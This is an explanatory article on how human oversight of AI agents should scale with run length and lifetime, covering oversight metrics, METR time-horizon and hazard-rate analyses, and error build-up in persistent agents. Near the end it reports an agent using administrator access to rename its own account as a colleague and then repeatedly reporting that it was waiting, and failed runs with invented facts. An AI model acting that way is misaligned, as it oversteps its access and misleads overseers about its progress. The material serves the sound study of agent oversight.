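# Do AI agents need more or less human oversight the longer they run?

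## What it means to need more or less oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits the relevant files, runs the tests, and keeps editing until the tests pass. A run is the work an agent does from its starting instruction until it stops. Some runs now last hours or days, and the people who start them have to decide how much time to spend supervising them. Supervision includes reviews, which are planned checks of the agent's work, and interventions, in which a person stops, corrects or redirects the agent partway through a run. The question is whether an agent needs more or less supervision per hour of work as its lifetime, the time it operates without a reset, gets longer.

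Some agents have no planned end. A persistent agent keeps memory, goals or permissions from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time. It starts a run when an event arrives, such as a message or a timer, then saves a record of what happened and stops until the next event. OpenAI launched agents of this type in September 2026, and they come with their own cloud computers, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. A persistent agent that answers a company's suppliers by email might work for an hour a day, split across a dozen short runs, for years.

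Arguments about how long to leave agents alone rely heavily on a measure called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on tasks that ranged from spotting the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against those times. A model has a two-hour horizon if its curve crosses 50% at tasks that take a person two hours.

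METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model can work alone, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that human completion time does not show how long an agent can safely go unattended.

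The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far. It is constant for a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age, but it rises for a machine part as the part wears out. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant rate roughly fits METR's early data. If the rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Time here is again measured by how long the tasks take humans, and whether the pattern holds outside METR's tasks is unknown.

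Those who expect agents to need less oversight over time point to reliability and earned trust. Better models fail less often on work of a given length, and a user who has watched an agent succeed hundreds of times has some reason to stop approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. Those who expect agents to need more oversight point to errors that accumulate and to overseers who get worse at the job. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long decision-making tasks, reports an accelerating hazard rate (the risk of failure at each point in a run) and advises operators to expect less from agents than a constant rate would predict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the attention and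 skill that overseers rely on. It traces the idea to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are counting different things.

### Four ways to count human time

A one-hour run might get 6 minutes of human review and an eight-hour run 30 minutes. Total oversight, meaning all the human time spent on a run, is five times higher for the longer run, but the oversight rate, meaning human minutes per hour of agent operation, falls from 6 to 3.75. The claim that longer runs need more oversight and the claim that they need less can therefore both describe these runs, depending on which measure is meant.

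Neither figure measures whether the work was good. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of ruining the job in each hour, the reviewer reliably spots a ruined job, and the team then discards the whole run. Nine in ten one-hour runs pass review, so each accepted hour of work takes 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7 minutes of human time. Only 43% of eight-hour runs pass (0.9 multiplied by itself eight times), and each accepted hour takes about 8.7 minutes. Moving from one-hour to eight-hour runs therefore cuts the oversight rate by more than a third but raises the human time per usable hour by nearly a third. That increase would be smaller if the team could salvage the good hours from a failed run, and larger if it had to clean up after one.

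Oversight can also be measured across all of an organisation's agents. If longer runs tempt an organisation to go from 10 agents to 40, its supervisors must spend a combined 150 minutes per hour instead of 60, even at the lower rate per agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a change in the nature of the job, since one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but with hundreds the problem is deciding which ones deserve scrutiny.

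| Human time | One-hour runs | Eight-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Per run | 6 min | 30 min |
| Per agent-hour | 6 min | 3.75 min |
| Per accepted hour of work | 6.7 min | 8.7 min |
| Across all agents, per hour (10 agents, then 40) | 60 min | 150 min |

The oversight rate also depends on which human minutes are counted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, found that they did little real-time monitoring. Much of their effort went into setting up the agent to prevent particular mistakes and revising its plan before it started. They also reviewed its work afterwards. If 12 minutes of such preparation are added to each run in the example, the oversight rate is 18 minutes an hour for the short run and 5.25 for the long one. The drop is now much steeper, but most of it comes from spreading the same preparation time over more hours,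 which doesn't make the agent any safer.

For persistent agents, an agent-hour can mean an hour of work or an hour of calendar time. The supplier-email agent works one hour in every 24, so a person who spends 6 minutes a day overseeing it provides 6 minutes of oversight per working hour, or 15 seconds per calendar hour. Working hours seem the better denominator for comparing agents, because a calendar figure makes any mostly idle agent seem to need little oversight. Calendar time still matters for some risks, because the agent's credentials stay valid while it is idle and the facts in its memory go out of date.

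### Three ways for a lifetime to get longer

In the simplest case, the same agent runs for longer. Its competence doesn't change, so whether it needs more or less oversight depends on its hazard rate, which is the chance that it fails in the next hour if it hasn't failed yet. If the rate is constant, the tenth hour is as risky as the first, and there is no reason to supervise the agent more or less closely as it runs. If the rate rises, later hours need more oversight.

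The risk of errors building up depends on how an agent's tasks are connected as well as how long it runs. METR notes that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent and could be split among many people. Similarly, if an agent handles unrelated support tickets all day, a mistake on one won't necessarily affect the next. But when an agent debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem, its early mistakes affect the later work.

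The case is different when people trust a better agent with longer jobs, because the better agent has a lower hazard rate. On Ord's model, an agent with a two-hour horizon fails half of its two-hour tasks, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon fails half of its eight-hour tasks. The second agent fails as often per run, but only a quarter as often per hour of task. If every run needed one review of fixed length, the human time per hour of task would also drop to a quarter.

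Halving the number of interventions an agent needs probably will not halve the human labour. According to a METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons, by a co-author of the time-horizon paper, such an agent will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. If each one takes twice as long, no time is saved. Converting time horizons into human time saved would, according to the same note, require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting, which needs much richer records, such as logs or screen recordings.

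The last case is the agent that never resets. Its runs may be short, so we can learn very little about it from run length. But it carries more and more from one run to the next. Zhu and Cai distinguish between conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable record of a task, a learned skill, and lasting authority to act. Suppose the supplier-email agent accepts a fraudster's new bank details in March and saves them as fact. Every payment run in June may then be quick and tidy but still pay the fraudster. A reviewer who looks only at the June runs would see an agent that followed its records correctly.

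People constantly confuse these cases. Zhu and Cai complain that people use "more agentic" to describe a stronger model, richer software around the model, a longer-lived task, or access to a more consequential environment, although none of these implies the others. The distinction affects how to read evidence such as METR's trend, which compares successive models on fresh attempts at separate tasks. The trend is good evidence about the case of a better agent given longer work, weak evidence about hour 200 of a single run, and almost no evidence about an agent with six months of memory.

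### What people supply and what a target requires

Most data on oversight record supplied oversight, meaning what people actually do. This can be more or less than required oversight, the least human supervision that keeps expected loss or failure under a stated target. For example, Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened less often per session over a period when its coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and takes this as a sign that the agent could handle more autonomy than it was getting. The higher success rate makes that interpretation plausible, but the drop in interventions alone could also mean that staff had become less watchful.

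People can also spend time on oversight while checking very little. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", where users click through so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them. An organisation whose reviewers are fatigued in this way could log an hour of human review a day and catch almost nothing.

The oversight an agent requires therefore depends on how often it makes serious errors, how many of them a review catches, and what error rate the operator tolerates, so it can't be determined from a timesheet alone. Suppose an agent makes λ serious errors per hour, and a person who spends m minutes per agent-hour on oversight catches a share d(m) of them in time, called the detection rate. Then λ × (1 − d(m)) serious errors get through per hour. The required oversight rate is the smallest m that brings this figure down to the level the operator tolerates.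 It is zero for some agents, while for others no value of m is enough because no amount of human attention raises the detection rate far enough.

How much failure is tolerable depends on the task. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical or results are hard to verify, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Under Ord's constant-rate model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon about 70 times shorter, or roughly seven minutes of human work. This is an extrapolation, and METR thinks nobody can estimate 99% horizons without much larger and better benchmarks. Still, it gives a sense of how much oversight an agent that usually succeeds would need to meet a stricter target.

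### A tolerance per hour or per lifetime

Whether an agent needs more or less oversight the longer it runs can depend entirely on how the operator defines the target for uncaught errors. Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a constant rate of one per 100 hours, and the operator tolerates one uncaught error per 1,000 hours. Reviewers must then catch 90% of the errors whether the run lasts ten hours or a thousand, so the required oversight rate does not depend on the length of the run.

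Now let the operator tolerate a 1% chance of an uncaught error over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent is the same.

| Lifetime | Tolerated rate of uncaught errors | Share that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 1 per 100 hours | none |
| 10 hours | about 1 per 1,000 hours | 90% |
| 1,000 hours | about 1 per 100,000 hours | 99.9% |

A reviewer who was allowed to miss one error in ten is now allowed to miss only one in a thousand. The agent needs much more oversight per hour only because the operator defined the tolerance over a longer period.

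The right form of tolerance depends on the consequences of a failure. If errors are separate and recoverable, like a wrongly coded invoice, a per-hour tolerance makes sense because doubling the work doubles both the errors and the benefit. A lifetime tolerance fits better when a single failure, such as deleting a production database or leaking customer records, can undo all the benefit, since the operator then cares about the chance that it ever happens.

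But a lifetime tolerance has a loophole. An operator could replace one agent that runs for 1,000 hours with a hundred agents that run for ten hours each, and allow each a 1% chance of failure. Each agent would then need only the 90% reviewer, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Resetting an agent helps if it lowers the hazard rate, for example by clearing bad notes out of memory. Otherwise it only spreads the same risk across more agents.

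Aviation regulators addressed the same problem by counting failures over whole fleets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on showing that aircraft systems are safe, defines each class of failure both in words and as a number. An "extremely improbable" failure is one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type, and its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The two definitions are consistent for a fleet of, say, a thousand aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of such failures over the fleet's life is 0.05. The per-hour figure is strict because the fleet flies so many hours, and an operator of AI agents could derive a per-hour tolerance in the same way from the total hours that all its agents will run.

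Aviation's failure-rate targets have limits as a model for agents. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines, and meeting them is some evidence that a design is safe but may not be enough. Reliability is also harder to define for agents than for aircraft systems. Engineers define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that this definition does not transfer directly to agents, because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure. The supplier-email agent will encounter new suppliers, software and kinds of fraud over its lifetime. Anyone who sets it a target of one failure per 100,000 hours also has to specify which tasks and permissions the target covers and which events count as a failure.

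## Measuring how the failure rate changes during a run

A person supervising a ten-hour run has to decide how much attention to save for the later hours. If the hazard rate rises during the run, the later hours need more checking, and if it falls, they can be checked less. The level of the hazard rate affects how long an agent can go between reviews. Whether the rate rises, falls or stays constant affects whether a longer run needs more or less oversight per hour than a shorter one.

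Most of the evidence comes from METR's time-horizon tests, which record whether an agent completed a task but not when it went wrong. Researchers have argued for much of 2026 about whether they can infer from such results how the hazard rate changes during a run.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula that METR fits to each agent's results:

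chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With an eight-hour horizon and a β of 1, an agent would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The longest time horizons more than doubled in early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the 12-hour estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026,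 METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its newest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

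The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent with a measured horizon of 16 hours might have a true horizon as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

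### Constant and falling hazard rates

Ord argues for a constant hazard rate by treating a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole. If each hour carries the same risk, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This model implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. In the early METR results that Ord used for comparison, the ratio was about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59). The model fit human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

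Hamilton (2026) tested whether a changing hazard rate would fit better, using the Weibull curve, a standard model of machine failure and patient survival. The curve adds one parameter, the shape k, to Ord's model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1.

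The shape makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. The table shows three agents that each have a 50% chance of getting through 16 hours of work.

| Shape k | Chance of failing in hour 1 | Chance of lasting 16 hours | Chance of lasting 64 hours | Chance of failing in hour 64, if still on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (falling) | 9.5% | 50% | 16% | 2.0% |
| 1 (constant) | 4.2% | 50% | 6% | 4.2% |
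| 1.3 (rising) | 1.9% | 50% | 1.5% | 8.2% |

These agents would have the same 50% horizon on METR's chart, but they need very different supervision. For the agent with a shape of 0.7, the first hour is almost five times as risky as the 64th. For the agent with a shape of 1.3, the 64th hour is more than four times as risky as the first, and this agent is about a tenth as likely as the other to get that far.

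Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and a shape of about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and the failure rate falls even faster for people. The result persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". He added that newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task but similar shapes, clustered around 0.6.

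Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, with each doing better on seven models. The two curves nearly coincide around the 50% point, where most of the information is, and diverge at high success rates. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts an agent's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, and that the data give no reason to prefer either estimate. Hamilton also warned that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data.

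### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling rate

Mixing length and difficulty undermines the whole inference. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour on easy tasks and a constant 50% chance on hard ones. An evaluator who cannot tell which tasks are which sees only the combined success rate.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Combined success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
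|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 5.5% |

The apparent hazard rate falls from 27.5% to 5.5% per hour, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. The apparent rate drops because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

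Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem affects every agent whose METR curve has a β of 1 or less. Some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates reproduces such a curve exactly, and so does some mixture in which every task has a rising rate. A Weibull fit has the same weakness, because the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within each task. Hamilton's fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a within-task shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant rate (a shape of 1), varied the difficulty, and obtained a fitted shape of 0.53.

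Some of METR's tasks are much harder for agents than others, even when they take people similar amounts of time. METR looked at tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail every task, most would have had mixed results.

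An operator who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones can still make some use of the falling curve. In the example, if a reviewer confirms after four hours that a run is on course, there is a 93% chance that the task is an easy one, and the chance of failure in the fifth hour is 8%, compared with 27.5% in the first. Across a large group of mixed tasks, this would justify lighter supervision later in a run. But the 8% figure applies only if a reviewer has confirmed that the run is on course, since an unchecked run may already have failed. It also doesn't apply to a task that the operator knows is hard, which still has a 50% chance of failing in the next hour.

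### What repeated runs can reveal

Testing an agent several times on the same task provides some of the missing information. In the example, the agent completes 43.9% of four-hour tasks. If all of those tasks were equally hard, it would succeed on both of two attempts 19% of the time (0.439 squared). It actually does so 33.4% of the time, because its successes are concentrated on the easy tasks.

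The agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks is also 33.4%. The two figures must match when hazard rates are constant, because two attempts at a four-hour task then involve the same total risk as one attempt at an eight-hour task. If the hazard rate rose during each task, the eight-hour attempt would be riskier, so the chance of succeeding twice on a four-hour task would match the success rate on tasks shorter than eight hours. If the hazard rate fell, that chance would match the success rate on tasks longer than eight hours.

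In Zhao's formula, the chance of succeeding twice on a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding once on a task of length t × 2^(1/k), where k is the shape. For the four-hour tasks, the matching length would be 10.8 hours if k is 0.7, 8 hours if k is 1, and 6.8 hours if k is 1.3. An evaluator can find the matching length from the results and solve for k.

The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent, and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones. Interpreting k as a change during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be if it were the whole task. That could easily be false, because an eight-hour programming task might involve a bigger codebase than a four-hour one, which would make its first four hours harder too. The success rate would then fall steeply with task length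 even if the hazard rate were constant within every task.

Results recorded only at the end of each task usually cannot reveal the error. Zhao showed that if these results are consistent with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can use them to tell whether the assumption holds. Testing it requires a check partway through the task.

### Whether longer tasks are harder from the start

Zhao ran four experiments of this kind and fixed the main analyses in advance. Each problem was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, then had to multiply by one coefficient and add another at every step. Zhao asked for either 24 or 48 steps and kept the first 24 identical, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the length of the task. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times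 at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The last used gpt-oss-20b, another open model, and doubled the lengths because 48 steps were easier for that model.

| Experiment | Steps requested | Loss of accuracy on the shared first half (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, same settings | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
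| Replication, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption, that accuracy on the early steps is the same whether or not the task continues, failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the recommended settings, most of the extra errors came late in those 24 steps. Qwen3-8B failed 1.8% of the time on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% of the time when it continued.

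Longer input lists seem to be the main cause of the loss in accuracy. Lengthening them added only 144 tokens (fragments of text) to the prompt but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking that model for more steps without lengthening the lists made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

Zhao also compared the two halves of the longer runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. If the average hazard rate did not rise during a run, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual chance was below that square by 50 to 63 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by 13 points on gpt-oss-20b. Risk therefore built up faster in the second half on at least some problems, but the test doesn't show that it did on most.

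When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. A reviewer who confirms an intermediate result and restarts the agent from it might get a similar benefit. But the restart also shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning from view, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of supplying the correct value. The problems were pure arithmetic, with no tools or environment, so the size of the effect on agents doing real work is unknown.

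### What METR's data show about the shape

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's published data, which cover 170 tasks in the older release and 228 in the newer one. The hazard rate did not clearly fall in any of the main analyses. For leading models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes), the estimates mostly indicated a rising rate, with typical shape values of about 2.6 in the older data and 1.9 in the newer.

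| Analysis | Older data: models with a clearly rising rate | Newer data: models with a clearly rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The evidence for a rising failure rate is fragile. Excluding tasks whose human completion times METR estimated makes it disappear from the newer data. It also depends on the prefix assumption, which did not hold in the arithmetic experiments, and the deviation was in the direction that would make a constant rate appear to rise.

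Zhao concludes that METR's data are compatible with two explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or longer tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take to do them suggests. Supervisors would need to check the later hours more closely if agents get worse during a task, but if long tasks are harder throughout, they would need to check more closely from the start and would have no special reason to focus on the end.

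The human times may add another distortion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent's success rate would therefore hardly drop between 2 and 30 minutes, so its hazard rate would look unusually low there even if the agent had not changed.

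### Accuracy within a run

Studies that score every step can measure changes during a run more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. On its longer tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, which the paper interprets as a rising hazard rate.

The drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the hazard rate, the chance per step of a first mistake, rises during a run. The study also found that agents rarely recovered after their first mistake, so more of the steps in the last third of a run are by agents that have already made one. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance per step of making its first mistake, and afterwards gets only a fifth of steps right. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy would fall from 0.87 in the first third to 0.57 in the last. To measure the hazard rate, the study would need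 to count only first mistakes, among runs with no earlier mistakes.

Another of the study's results fits a constant failure rate better. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined with the number of steps as it would if every step carried the same risk. In some of the exceptions, success dropped suddenly. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links with a search tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps and 13% over sixteen, whereas a constant failure rate would have given 76% over sixteen.

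The study's tasks were synthetic exercises, such as tracking account balances or making a series of edits to a short string. It tested models that are old and weak by late-2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. An agent that can finish work that takes a person a week has a far lower hazard rate than any of these, so the study's success rates should not be used to plan supervision for current agents.

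Its finding on the cause of the decline appears to conflict with Zhao's. Success fell faster with length when the researcher shortened the text the agent could see, which suggests that the number of steps mattered more than the amount of text. In Zhao's experiments, a longer prompt caused most of the decline. But the experiments changed the text in different ways. Shortening it removed some of the agent's record of its own work, while Zhao's longer lists added numbers that the model didn't need for the first half of the task.

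### Human time, clock time and steps

Evaluators can measure a hazard rate per hour of human task time (how long a human would need for the task), per hour of clock time or per step. The choice of unit can affect whether the rate appears to rise, fall or stay flat during a run. METR's horizons are in human task time, the oversight rate is in clock time, and the step-by-step studies use steps.

Converting a failure rate between human task time and clock time can change how much supervision an agent seems to need. If an agent has a 5% chance of failure per hour of human task time and works four times as fast as a person, it has about a 19% chance of failure per clock hour. If a new version works twice as fast but is no more accurate, its failure rate per clock hour roughly doubles, while the risk on each task stays the same. The rate per clock hour can also change within a run for reasons unrelated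 to competence. For example, an agent is unlikely to make a mistake while it waits three hours for a test to finish.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) shows how much the unit matters. The study tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks of very different lengths, covering software engineering, web research and document processing. It grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. The first row of the table gives the share of runs that fully succeeded. The other rows give the average score for each type of work, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

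| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Software engineering score | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research score | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing score | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success was slightly higher on tasks of more than two hours than on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, so it did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. The score for software engineering halved across the full range of task lengths, while the score for document processing barely changed. One likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

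How the hazard rate appears to change during a run depends heavily on the unit used to measure length. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of tasks that take a human up to five minutes. If its hazard rate were constant per minute of human time, it would complete at most about 17% of tasks that take two hours or more, but it completed 79.8% of them. Its hazard rate seems to fall steeply when measured in human time.

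Khanal and colleagues conclude instead that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. They base this on two of the weaker models and assume that each group of tasks up to two hours takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Under the same assumption, a constant failure rate predicts average success rates across all ten models of 62% and 46% for the two middle groups, close to the observed 60% and 51%. If the number of steps doubles again for the longest tasks, the prediction is 29%, far below the observed 52%. So success falls faster than predicted for some weak models, but not for the ten models as a whole.

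The study also suggests that longer tasks can be harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 2% and 11%. The simpler explanation is that the first subtask was harder in the longer tasks, since the agents had completed no earlier subtask whose errors could carry over. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that lead to more errors, which may be part of it. Short and long tasks began with different subtasks, so this isn't a clean test like Zhao's, but the agents were using tools on realistic work.

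### Measuring the hazard rate of a deployed agent

The published evidence doesn't establish that agents become safer or more dangerous as a run goes on, so it doesn't support cutting supervision late in a run. An operator who runs many similar tasks can measure directly how the failure rate changes by recording how far into each run failures occur.

An operator can test whether the failure rate changes during a run by comparing the run's two halves, as Zhao does. The operator sets the agent the same eight-hour tasks several times each, and a reviewer records whether each run is still correct after four hours and after eight. The operator then compares the share of runs that are correct at eight hours with the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which both are correct at four hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the two shares should be about equal, even if some tasks are much harder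 than others. If 20% of runs are correct at eight hours but both runs are correct at four hours in 33% of pairs, runs are failing at a higher rate in the second half on at least some of the tasks. The hours can be clock hours, as long as the reviewer checks every run at the same points.

The hard part is deciding whether an unfinished run is still correct. In Zhao's arithmetic problems, every step had a known answer, but half-finished software may contain a bug that the agent would find and fix an hour later. A reviewer who counts every such bug as a failure will overestimate the early hazard rate, but one who counts only the mistakes the agent never fixes can't finish scoring the four-hour check until the run ends.

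## Finding errors that build up in persistent agents

A hazard rate measures how often an agent goes wrong, but not how long each error causes harm. After a short run, a reviewer accepts or rejects the work, and the harm usually ends there. A persistent agent can save a false belief to its memory and act on it for months. It can also drift away from the goal its operator set, or send a payment that can't be reversed by restarting the agent. If nobody notices these errors, the harm per hour can grow the longer the agent runs, even if its rate of new errors doesn't rise.

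### One mistake and 81 turns of waiting

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login for the company's chat system. The run went wrong in four steps:

1. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
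2. It sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex.
3. It concluded that it had asked Alex, and began to wait.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

The agent made its mistakes in roughly the first 17 of its 98 actions and spent the rest of the run waiting. A reviewer who read only the later steps would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague, which is often the right thing to do. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to look up who received the message. The evidence appeared twice in what the agent could see, but the agent did nothing about it.

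Only two of the 98 actions, setting the new account name and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who checked those two could have ignored the rest. Restarting the agent from a copy saved before the mistake would have removed its false belief about Alex, but the chat system would still have listed the account under the wrong name.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

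Wang and colleagues at Villanova University looked for similar patterns in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The renamed-account run is not one of the 95. Claude, an AI model, read the full record of each run and identified the earliest error that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and any evidence against the error that appeared in between.

| Measure | Result |
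|---|---|
| Median position of the first error | 18% of the way through the run |
| Median distance from that error to the visible failure | 67% of the run |
| Runs with evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| Runs in which an agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| Runs in which an agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 |
| Runs in which the response fully removed the error | 0 |
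| Runs that restoring the agent's earlier state would have fixed | 35 |

The first two rows cover 88 of the 95 runs. In 71 runs, the error first affected what the agents knew or planned, such as a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. The most common cause was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information (40 runs), followed by an invented fact or result (25 runs). In 74 runs, the agents kept the false information and used it again.

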